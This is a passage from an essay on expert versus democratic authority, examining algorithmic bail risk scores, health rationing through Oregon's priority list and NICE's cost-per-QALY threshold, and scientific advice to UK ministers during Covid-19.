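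Wang and colleagues conclude that we should presume such systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. They argue that the public has tolerated these tools because developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a tool that fails to deliver them exceeds the power people have entrusted to it. This argument is narrower than the one about who may rule. A tool that delivered all three would meet only a minimum condition for legitimacy, and Wang and colleagues add that courts and agencies often hand policy choices to a private developer without realising it.

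A defender of the scores can answer that judges have most of the same faults. Judges also predict from arrest records, their errors also fall unevenly on different groups, and nobody can inspect how they reach their predictions. Wang and colleagues agree that human judgement is noisy, biased and costly. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative, including abolishing it, would fix its faults without causing other serious harm. So the dispute over any particular score depends largely on whether it does better than the judges it would guide or replace, which researchers can test.

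Even if a risk score outperformed judges, it would give liberty the same weight in every case. Judges who disagree about how much liberty is worth will make different decisions, and people can argue about those decisions one case at a time. A single weight is an advantage when it is a good one, since a defendant's freedom no longer depends on which judge is sitting that day. But if the weight is wrong, the mistake affects every defendant in the county.

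### What judges do with the scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. Staff calculated the scores for every arrest but showed them to the judge only if the case number was even. In a 2023 paper on the first 1,891 cases, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that seeing the scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to how defendants behaved afterwards. In a later analysis, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following them automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made.

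*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of a large mid-Atlantic city, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined what happened when judges overrode an algorithm's advice. A judge might do this because she sees the facts differently or because she values liberty differently. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in being stricter will then do exactly as well as it does, so a worse result means that she is worse at telling defendants apart.

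By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by picking their overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. But the other 10% beat the algorithm, and their decisions were fairer. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent crime while on release.

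The two studies examined different tools in different courts and measured accuracy differently, so both may be right. Together they suggest that a court cannot safely assume a score will predict better than its own judges, even if formulas have done so elsewhere. They also undermine the common compromise in which a judge sees the score but makes the final decision. In the mid-Atlantic city, at least, that arrangement worked well with the best judges and badly with most of the others. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, so a court could tell them apart only by keeping records of their decisions.

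A legislature that had such records might allow only the best judges to depart from the score. This would be a reasonable use of accuracy, because judges in that city are legally required to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crimes. The legislature has already chosen the goal and is deciding who can best pursue it. The score would have only delegated authority, like the traders in futarchy. If judges also had to consider whether a defendant has small children at home, comparing defendants' misconduct rates would no longer show which judges were doing their job best.

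### Contesting a score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, kept the formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the scores, and that judges may consider COMPAS as long as it does not determine the sentence. The court also required reports that include the scores to carry a warning to judges about the tool's limits. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked.

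The case concerned sentencing, where the stakes differ from those at a bail hearing, but defendants have the same difficulty challenging a score in both settings. Checking the inputs doesn't show a defendant how much each one counted toward the score. A warning label doesn't help him much either, because he needs evidence that the score is wrong about him in particular.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved won 101 out of 109, while those who obtained none won 1 out of 11. Stewart cautions that this doesn't prove that the evidence caused the wins, since lawyers may fight harder for evidence in strong cases. He proposes a right to run a system again with altered inputs. A defendant could then see whether their risk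 score would drop without one disputed arrest, and the company could still keep its formula secret.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual methods for explaining an algorithm's output show at most that the algorithm is wrong about some case similar to the person's. They identify three kinds of evidence that, by the decision maker's own standards, should overturn a decision. The first is incorrect data, such as another man's conviction on the defendant's file. The second is a set of equally good models that give conflicting predictions about the defendant. The third is a fact that was left out of the model and outweighs everything included in it, like the professor's broken leg. In a bail case, this might be a stroke that has left the defendant unable to walk.

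These grounds protect people from factual mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave the cut-off outside their scheme, although they accept that people can object to it on ethical grounds. A defendant with a correct score of 30% in a county that detains at 20% has no error to correct. If he thinks the county cares too little about jailing harmless people, he has to raise that with whoever set the cut-off, because an appeal against his score won't reach them.

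## Rationing health care: Oregon's list and England's NICE

England publishes the cost threshold it uses to judge new medicines, whereas few defendants could find out what risk threshold their county uses. Since April 2026, England's threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Economists can estimate what a treatment costs and how much good it does, but somebody still has to decide which patients go without when the money runs out. Around 1990, Oregon tried to make that decision with a formula. England gave the decision to an expert agency, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and in 2026 ministers took back part of that responsibility.

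### Counting health in QALYs

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, combines length and quality of life in one number. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in poor health usually falls in between. Suppose patients with a lung disease now live for two years at a quality of 0.5, which is 1 QALY. With a new drug they would live for four years at 0.7, or 2.8 QALYs. The drug adds 1.8 QALYs, so if it costs £45,000 more than current care, the cost per QALY gained is £45,000 ÷ 1.8 = £25,000.

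The quality weights come from the public. In one common method, interviewers ask people to imagine ten years in some state of health, such as being unable to wash without help, and then ask how many years in full health would be equally good. Someone who answers "seven" gives that state a weight of 0.7. Using the average answers as weights can put disabled people at a disadvantage. If the public gives life in a wheelchair a weight of 0.8, extending a wheelchair user's life by ten years adds 8 QALYs, while the same extension for someone in full health adds 10.

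Experts choose the questions, and new questions can change which treatments look worthwhile. In 2026 NICE moved from a questionnaire with three levels for each health problem to one with five. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the drug industry's trade body, Lamb (2026) warns that this could restrict access to medicines that improve patients' lives without extending them. Suppose the weight for a painful condition rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while the drugs for it work as well as before. A drug that gives patients two more years in that condition now adds 1 QALY instead of 0.8, and a drug that takes away the pain for two years adds 1 instead of 1.2.

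### Why a tooth cap ranked beside an appendectomy

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, to free money for basic care. Later that year a seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, died of leukaemia while his family was raising money for a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, proposed that Oregon instead cover everyone below the poverty line and limit the treatments it paid for. A commission would rank the treatments. The legislature would decide how far down the list to fund, but could not change the order.

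The commission's first draft, in May 1990, ranked more than 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment by cost per QALY, cheapest first. It divided the cost of each treatment by the expected gain in quality of life multiplied by the number of years the gain would last. In *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991), the physician David Hadorn picked out four entries that had landed close together:

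| Treatment | Gain in quality | Years it lasts | Cost | Cost per QALY | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | $119 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $118 | 372 |
| Splints for a jaw-joint disorder | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | $123 | 376 |
| Appendectomy | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 | 377 |

(The costs per QALY here use Hadorn's rounded figures, so they differ slightly from the commission's own.)

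Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb, can both kill. An appendectomy adds about 47 QALYs (0.97 × 48), and a tooth cap adds only 0.32. But for the price of one appendectomy, Oregon could cap 151 teeth, which would add 48 QALYs in total. By the formula, the two uses of the money were almost equally good.

The commissioners found this absurd and started again. They sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by their own judgement, after public meetings and a telephone survey. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that make little or no difference last. The commissioners used data on outcomes to rank treatments within each category, then moved some entries by hand. *Priority setting* (Dixon and Welch, 1991) counted 714 condition-treatment pairs on the new list and described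 the method as a cost formula that also included public attitudes and values.

Oregon needed federal permission to use the list. In 1992 the first Bush administration refused, saying that the ranking discriminated against disabled people because it was based partly on the public's views about quality of life. Oregon removed those views from the ranking, the Clinton administration approved the plan in 1993, and it began in 1994.

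### Poor data or a missing value?

The physician David Eddy argued that Oregon had not given cost-effectiveness a fair test. The commission had only rough figures for costs and benefits, and many of its condition-treatment pairs grouped patients who had little in common. Cost per QALY is especially easy to get wrong when the benefit is small. If the true gain from a tooth cap was 0.02 instead of 0.08, its cost per QALY was $476 and it belonged much lower on the list. The same 0.06 error for appendectomy would have raised its cost per QALY only from $123 to $132.

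Hadorn thought better data would not have saved the list. He blamed its failure on the "rule of rescue", the ethicist Albert Jonsen's 1986 term for the duty people feel to save an identifiable person from imminent death, regardless of what else the money could do. Under the formula, enough small benefits to many people can outweigh saving one person's life, and many people reject that trade-off.

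Part of the outrage probably came from people comparing one tooth cap with one appendectomy, when the ranking was based on comparing 151 caps with one appendectomy. But few of them would probably have let the patient die even after hearing about the other 150 teeth. In the 1990s the Norwegian health economist Erik Nord and others asked people to choose directly between helping a few very sick patients and many mildly sick ones. People gave the very sick far more priority than their own quality weights implied. So both explanations seem right, but better forecasting could fix only the problem that the first describes.

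It doesn't follow that Oregon should have adopted the rule of rescue, which favours patients whom others can see. The public knew Coby Howard's name and had seen his photograph, but nobody knew whose lives basic care would save, including the people themselves. Whether a visible death deserves more weight than an invisible one is a value question. Giving extra weight to severe illness is a different rule, since an unknown patient can be just as ill as a famous one.

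### NICE and the price of a QALY

The British government set up NICE in 1999. When NICE recommends a medicine, the National Health Service (NHS) in England must normally fund it within three months. NICE (2025) reports that it recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, or about 70 a year. NICE usually recommends a medicine if its cost per QALY, compared with current care, is within or below the threshold range, which was £20,000 to £30,000 until 2026. Its committees also hear from patients, carers and clinicians before deciding.

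NICE has a threshold because the NHS takes the money for a new drug from other patients' care. The government assumes in its own assessments that the NHS could gain a QALY elsewhere for £15,000. If NICE approves a drug that costs £3 million and adds 100 QALYs, or £30,000 for each, the NHS loses 100 QALYs overall, because the same money would have added 200 elsewhere. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill cite an estimate that medicines NICE approved between 2000 and 2020 added 3.75 million healthy years of life, while five million were lost elsewhere.

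The old range did not come from any such calculation, or from a forecast or a vote. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), NICE formally adopted it in 2004 because it matched the committees' past decisions and seemed a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access.

Since 2022 NICE has also given extra weight to severe illness. It estimates how many QALYs patients will lose compared with healthy people of the same age and sex. If they lose at least 12, or 85% of what they would otherwise have had, each QALY from the treatment counts as 1.2. If they lose at least 18, or 95%, it counts as 1.7. For example, if a disease leaves 40-year-olds with 14 more QALYs instead of 34, they lose 20, so a drug that costs £50,000 per QALY counts as costing £50,000 ÷ 1.7, or about £29,400, and can pass. NICE chose the weights for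 budgetary rather than ethical reasons, so that they would cost the NHS about as much as an earlier rule favouring patients near the end of life. For very rare diseases the threshold is £100,000 to £300,000, partly because, according to NICE, companies find it hard to develop medicines for so few patients.

### Thirty citizens

NICE recognised early that its experts had no special authority to settle questions like these. In 2002 it created a Citizens Council of thirty people. Independent recruiters chose them to resemble the population of England and Wales in age, sex, ethnicity and social background, and excluded anyone who worked for the NHS or the drug industry. Members met for two or three days at a time to question witnesses on a topic NICE had set, debate it and vote.

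The council advised that NICE should not value one age group's health above another's, but could consider age where it affected how much a treatment would help or harm. NICE adopted this advice. The council also wanted decisions to reflect how severe an illness was. NICE's committees could already consider severity informally, but NICE did not introduce general weights for it until 2022.

In 2006 NICE asked its Citizens Council about the rule of rescue, the question that had divided people over Oregon's list, and most members wanted some form of the rule for exceptional cases. NICE declined, arguing that it had to consider all present and future patients, including anonymous ones with nobody to speak for them. This is a good argument, and a council of thirty can't bind a country of more than fifty million. But NICE was overruling a cross-section of the public on a value question, and its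 skill at estimating QALYs didn't entitle it to do that. Any right it had came from ministers and Parliament, who had given the decision to its board.

The council's influence also depended on what NICE chose to ask it. In 2008 NICE asked the council when its committees should depart from the threshold, but not what the threshold should be. The council stopped meeting in the following decade, and NICE now consults the public through a different programme.

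### A threshold in a trade deal

On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the threshold would rise to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY as part of an agreement with the United States. American tariffs on British medicines would be zero for at least three years, and Britain would pay more for new drugs. At the top of the range, a company whose drug adds half a QALY per patient could previously charge up to £15,000 more than the cost of current care, and can now charge up to £17,500 more.

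At the time of the announcement, only NICE's board could change the threshold, and it had to do so for reasons connected with health and social care. Ministers therefore proposed to give themselves that power. Of the 203 people and organisations who answered the consultation, 76% opposed dropping NICE's duty to consult on changes that ministers ordered, and many feared political interference. Some businesses objected because they wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods, including its discount rate. The Department of Health and Social Care kept its plan almost unchanged, arguing in *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) that the threshold is "a matter of public policy". The power took effect on 24 March 2026 and the higher threshold in April.

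The public evidence for the new figure was thin. NICE expected it to allow three to five more medicines a year. A minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Drugs* refers to a joint cost analysis by NICE and NHS England, but the Nuffield Trust (2025), a health research charity, found that by 19 December the government had produced no official estimate of the cost to the NHS drug bill. The impact assessment for the new power contained no costs or benefits, because the power alone would not change any price. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that a House of Lords committee complained that ministers had not explained the policy clearly enough, and that in April a committee of both Houses drew attention to what it called an "unusual or unexpected use of the enabling power".

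Cross and colleagues then estimated that the whole agreement, which also commits Britain to double its spending on new medicines as a share of GDP, would cost the English NHS £44.7 billion by the end of 2036. They predicted about 229,000 extra deaths if that money came out of other care. The government disputes such figures and told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the deal would not take essential funding from frontline services.

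*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that this method leaves out what the NHS gets in return for what it gives up. New medicines benefit patients, and they often become more than 90% cheaper when their patents expire. The agreement may also bring investment, such as the £300 million that AstraZeneca announced in April 2026. The same method, applied to the recent pay rise for resident doctors in England, gives 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, a figure nobody has seriously proposed.

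Leaving out the benefits is a serious fault, although three to five extra medicines a year are unlikely to make up for £44.7 billion. The pay comparison is less damaging than it looks, because money spent on salaries could have saved lives elsewhere. But it is a useful reminder that nobody can check the 229,000 figure against outcomes, since the NHS that would have existed without the agreement will never be observed. Nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released, either. Industry figures have the same limitation. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports that in November the drug companies' association estimated how many people might gain. The estimate leaves out people who might lose.

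The dispute continues. Just Treatment's *Pharma greed kills* announces a court challenge by campaigners, and pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* reports that the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office in September to investigate.

### Aims, means and central banks

Like the traders in futarchy, NICE has only delegated authority. Elected politicians set its purpose, let it choose the means and can take the power back. Jeffrey, who wants some institutions to rule because of what they know, suggests a test for distinguishing delegated authority from an institution's own authority. An institution with its own authority could issue binding decisions even if elected officials never approved them. NICE fails that test. When ministers changed the threshold, critics called the decision harmful and possibly unlawful, but they did not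 argue that the NHS should keep using the old threshold because NICE knew better.

Ministers kept to this division in one respect, since they can set the threshold but cannot tell NICE what to recommend about a particular product. In September 2026, Bone (2026) reported in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* that NICE had provisionally turned down the twice-yearly injection. NICE accepted that the injection reduced the risk of HIV, but not that it was worth the cost to the NHS.

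A threshold reflects both a choice of aim and a judgement about how to achieve it. If the aim is to get as much health as possible from a fixed budget, the right threshold is whatever the NHS pays to gain a QALY elsewhere. That is a question of fact, and the economists' estimate is far below £35,000. The higher figure makes sense only if the country also wants something else, such as exports, investment or earlier access to new drugs. An elected government may pursue those aims, but this one changed the threshold without saying how much health it would give up for them, which made a value choice look like a technical adjustment.

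Central banks separate setting goals from choosing how to meet them more clearly. In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer called these goal independence and instrument independence. The Bank of England has only instrument independence, since the Treasury sets the inflation target, now 2%, and the Bank chooses the interest rate to meet it. The European Central Bank also has some goal independence, because the EU treaties require it to keep prices stable but let it decide what "stable" means. NICE used to resemble the European Central Bank because it chose its own threshold, but since March 2026 it has been closer to the Bank of England.

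Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should give an agency this much insulation from politicians. His main conditions are that:

- legislators can state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency meets it
- the public's preferences about the goal are fairly settled
- politicians would struggle to keep their own promises about it
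- there is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work
- the agency does not have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses

He also wants the agency to publish its principles and answer to the legislature in public.

Setting interest rates meets these conditions reasonably well, though each change helps savers at the expense of borrowers, or the reverse. Health rationing fails the last one, because it consists of choosing who gains and who loses. On Tucker's view, then, elected politicians should set the threshold and the severity weights, and NICE should apply them.

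But the condition about promises supports the opposite conclusion. Ministers face strong pressure to pay for whichever drug is in the news. From 2011 a special Cancer Drugs Fund paid for treatments that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed, and by 2016 it had cost more than £1 billion. A threshold that a foreign government can bargain over faces similar pressure. Parliament could address both problems by setting the threshold itself after a public debate and making it hard for ministers to change between reviews. The Office of Health Economics' *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* points to the end of the three-year tariff guarantee as a natural date for a first review.

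### Does a fair procedure settle anything?

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin start from the fact that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about rationing. No accepted principle settles how many tooth caps Oregon should treat as worth one appendectomy. In *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), they argue that a decision can still be legitimate if the people who make it follow a fair process, which they call "accountability for reasonableness". Decision makers must publish their reasons, which must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited money. Patients must be able to challenge decisions and get them revised, and someone must enforce these requirements. NICE drew on these ideas when it wrote its principles.

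Critics reply that such a process hides the disagreement instead of resolving it. Suppose one committee member wants to help the sickest patients and another wants to help the largest number. Both reasons are relevant, so the process permits either decision, and whoever sits on the committee decides which value takes priority. Sigurd Lauridsen and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2009 that, as it stands, the condition about relevant reasons cannot make decisions legitimate. The condition has the same weakness as Estlund's appeal to qualified points of view, since somebody first has to decide who counts as fair-minded.

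The tariff agreement shows why that condition matters. Many doctors do not consider access to American markets a relevant reason for postponing a patient's heart operation, but a trade minister might, since exports help to pay for hospitals. Daniels and Sabin's wording favours the doctors, but only by assuming an answer to the disputed question of which reasons are relevant.

The other conditions are more useful. Cross and colleagues and their critics disagree about almost everything in the agreement, but both want the government to publish its full assessment of the costs and benefits. If it did, people could see how much health the ministers were willing to give up for exports, and could vote against them for it. Publishing the reasons for a decision makes it harder to disguise a value choice as a calculation, even if it doesn't make anyone agree with the choice.

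The right to appeal is less useful to the people who may lose most. A company whose drug NICE rejects gets a written decision and can contest it. If a clinic cuts back on blood pressure checks because its budget went on new medicines, a man who has a stroke two years later will have no written decision to contest and will probably never know that there was a decision.

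## Scientific advice in the Covid-19 pandemic

In 2026 British ministers defended their control of NICE's cost threshold by calling it a matter of public policy. In 2020, facing much bigger decisions about health, ministers instead said they were "following the science". *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report by UK Covid-19 Inquiry chair Heather Hallett (2025) on how the UK's four governments made decisions, records that the British government used some version of the phrase at 15 of its 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. In those weeks it closed schools and ordered people to stay at home. These measures raised the value question of how much schooling, income and liberty the country should give up to prevent deaths.

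The scientific advice came mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. More than 350 scientists contributed over two years. They debated the evidence, officials recorded a single agreed view in the minutes, and Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson. SAGE could only advise, so it lacked even the delegated authority of NICE. The Government Office for Science wrote in a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that balancing the competing considerations was a job for elected politicians.

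At first ministers planned to slow the virus rather than stop it. On 10 March Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, emailed a Downing Street adviser a paper he was extremely keen for Johnson to see, as a lawyer recounts in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023). By 13 March, according to the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought and that patients might overwhelm the hospitals. On 16 March Ferguson's team published Report 9, its ninth report on the virus, and the same day Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. Schools closed to most pupils on 20 March, and Johnson announced a compulsory lockdown three days later. Report 9 became the best-known reason for the change, although the government's first plan was in trouble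 before the report came out.

### What Report 9 forecast

In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated a population whose members met at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. If nobody did anything about it, the virus would infect 81% of the population. In a country of about 65 million, that means roughly half a million deaths.

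| Strategy | Measures | Forecast for Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 deaths |
| Mitigation | Sick people isolate, their households quarantine, over-70s cut their contacts | About 250,000 deaths, with peak demand for critical care eight times the available capacity |
| Suppression | Everyone cuts their contacts, sick people isolate, and schools close or households quarantine, or both | Far fewer deaths, but with measures in force most of the time until a vaccine arrives |

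The team varied the infection and death rates and found that this made little difference to how the policies compared. They also warned that people would probably change their behaviour without government orders, so the figure of 510,000 described a situation nobody really expected.

Modellers call this kind of estimate a scenario. A scenario estimates what would happen if certain conditions held, whereas a forecast estimates what will happen. Nobody can give a scenario a Brier score when its conditions never occur. Hallett found that ministers often confused scenarios with forecasts. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and newspapers and politicians then attacked the modellers because events had turned out differently.

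Ferguson and colleagues set the ethical and economic implications aside, except to note that "there is no easy policy decision to be made". Their model did not include lost schooling, bankruptcies or the value of being free to visit one's mother. It included the risk of death by age, which the team put at 9.3% for infected people over 80 and 0.006% for infected teenagers, but not how much the young should give up to protect the old.

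### Closing the schools

SAGE first considered school closures on 4 February 2020, but until March the government's general view was that schools should stay open, according to evidence its officials gave to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The education department had made no plans for closure by mid-March. Jon Coles, a former senior official there, called this an extraordinary dereliction of duty. Gavin Williamson, then education secretary, rejected that description when he appeared before the Inquiry.

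A model could estimate how closing schools would affect the epidemic, but it needed assumptions about what pupils would do instead. Report 9 assumed that they would have 50% more contact with people at home and 25% more in the community. The estimated effect also depended on the time frame. In October 2020 Ken Rice and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that, in the Imperial model, adding school closures to mitigation would relieve hospitals at the peak but increase the total number of deaths. The closures would leave more young people without immunity, which would lead to a later wave that reached the old. Whether that mattered depended on when a vaccine would arrive, which was also a question for forecasters.

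Other experts could have forecast the effects on learning. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues later combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's progress, with poorer children losing more. With better planning, ministers might have had a rough estimate of this loss in March 2020.

Suppose ministers had known from perfect forecasts that closing schools for another month would prevent 500 deaths, mostly of people with about ten years left to live, and that nine million pupils would each lose a tenth of a year's learning. The country would then give up 900,000 pupil-years of learning to save about 5,000 years of life, or 180 pupil-years for each year of life. No forecast could settle whether that is too much. People who count every death equally would consider these 500 deaths as bad as any other 500, while people who count years of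 life would consider them as bad as the deaths of about eighty 20-year-olds.

*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) applies NICE's test of cost-effectiveness to the whole pandemic. Subtracting recorded Covid deaths from the half a million deaths first predicted suggests that the measures saved up to 300,000 people, who would otherwise have lost about ten years of life each. Saving those three million years would have justified spending £90 billion at NICE's old upper limit of £30,000 per year of life. The National Audit Office put the cost of the government's Covid measures at £376 billion. The comparison is rough, because an uncontrolled epidemic would also have badly damaged many people's incomes. Applying a limit meant for new drugs to a national emergency is also a value choice, which the public never had a chance to discuss.

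### What the phrase did for ministers

Hallett concluded that the phrase "following the science" blurred the line between advice and policy and obscured ministers' accountability, because it implied that scientists had dictated the decisions. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, told her that ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" when decisions were unpalatable. Whitty thought it potentially misleading, and Vallance said that it conflated advice with policy. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had understood by 28 February, before the 15 press conferences, that many of the choices were moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle.

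Some ministers defended the phrase. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said that scientists had offered advice, which politicians considered before deciding. Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's first minister, called the phrase a comfort blanket that assured people their government was acting rationally. This defence has some merit, since frightened people need to know that somebody has looked at the evidence. But Nicola Sturgeon's government in Scotland offered that reassurance without hiding that ministers were making choices. On 23 April 2020 Sturgeon told the public that science would inform her decisions but would never be exact, so ministers would also have to make careful judgements.

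British ministers did not always follow the advice. They lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July 2020 although advisers had told them this was high-risk, and in September they rejected a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022) argues that at critical times policy failed to take adequate account of the scientific evidence. Ministers were entitled to reject advice, since they had to consider jobs and schools as well as infections. But if they could reject it in September, they could also have rejected it in March, so they were responsible for the March decisions too.

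Ministers who say that the science required them to close schools, instead of saying that they decided preventing deaths was worth the closures, direct voters' objections to scientists whom voters can't remove. Politicians, as well as experts, can therefore gain from the expert/boss fallacy, because they keep the power to decide while experts take the blame. Hallett thinks the phrase may have contributed to the abuse that scientists suffered. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, and his deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, told Hallett that people had threatened to cut his family's throats.

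Voters could not easily check the scientific advice. The government did not publish the minutes of SAGE's meetings until 29 May 2020, and it never routinely published the economic advice, which was limited. The Treasury had no estimate of the jobs or output that would be lost with or without a lockdown. Its September paper on the circuit breaker called the economic effects "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen without it. In October Johnson was still asking for serious economic analysis. The UK government has since acknowledged a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent way.

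### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's most quoted finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. A week can matter this much because infections grow exponentially. If they double every four days, they multiply by about 3.4 in a week.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry's executive summary had overstated the certainty of this figure by saying that modelling had "established" it. The regulator's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* adds that Ferguson had confirmed that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier. Moving only the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer people. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted that "established" was too strong. He kept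 the finding that the lockdown came a week late, because Hallett had based it on all the evidence rather than one model.

According to The Spectator Australia's *The Covid inquiry asked the wrong questions of Neil Ferguson* (2023), Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who advised the government on modelling, told the Inquiry that lockdown was disproportionate and a failure of public health policy. Hallett replied in effect that the loss of life without a lockdown would have been unacceptable. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, however, she says that she does not advocate lockdowns and that earlier, lighter measures might have avoided this one. "Disproportionate" and "unacceptable" are partly value judgements, so Woolhouse and Hallett could agree on every estimate and still disagree about the lockdown. The doctors Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) make a complaint that evidence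 could settle. They say in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* that the Inquiry never asked why advisers let mistaken scientific assumptions go unchallenged.

### Sweden, where the agency led

Swedish ministers have less control over their expert agencies than British ministers do. Sweden's constitution forbids ministers to interfere in how an agency applies the law to a particular case, and governments usually defer to agencies on technical matters. During the pandemic, the Public Health Agency and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, led policy and explained it to the public. Sweden relied mainly on recommendations, kept schools open for most children under 16, and never ordered a general lockdown.

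The government appointed a commission under a former judge, Mats Melin, which published its final report in February 2022. The commission thought that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been fundamentally right, because people kept more of their freedom than in many other countries. But it found the early measures too few and too late, and said that Sweden should have temporarily closed places such as restaurants and shopping centres in March 2020. It also criticised the government for depending too one-sidedly on the agency, whose director-general alone was ultimately responsible for its assessments, and concluded that ministers should have taken the lead from the start.

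Sweden had far more deaths per head in 2020 than Norway, Denmark or Finland, yet its excess mortality over the first three years of the pandemic was among the lowest in Europe. The commission's criticism of the agency's power doesn't depend on which figure one prefers. Even if Tegnell's advice had been perfect, someone whom Swedes could vote out of office should have answered for the balance between deaths and freedom.

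### Who should set the aims?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three relations between experts and politicians in a 1960s essay, *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*. In the technocratic model, experts work out what has to be done and politicians carry it out. In the decisionist model, which he associated with Max Weber, politicians choose the aims and experts supply the means. In the pragmatic model, which he took from John Dewey, the two sides revise aims and means together, in a discussion that also involves the public.

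The phrase "following the science" describes a technocracy, but Britain wasn't one. Vallance's rule that "science advisers advise and ministers decide" is decisionist. It's a good rule for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't describe well how people reach a decision. Hallett found that ministers gave SAGE no clear aims. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told her that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it didn't know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. So the modellers were guessing what ministers would tolerate, and ministers lacked detailed results that might have changed their minds.

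Telling ministers to state their aims first would not have solved this. A minister in early March could hardly decide whether to accept 250,000 deaths without knowing that there was an alternative and how many months it would last. This is Dewey's point about roast pork, and it favours the pragmatic model. Scotland moved some way towards that model in April 2020 with a framework for considering four harms together: deaths and illness from Covid, damage to other health care, social harm and economic harm. The framework did not specify how much weight ministers should give each harm. The main difficulty with the pragmatic model is that a country can't hold a long public discussion while infections double every few days, so much of the discussion has to happen before the emergency.

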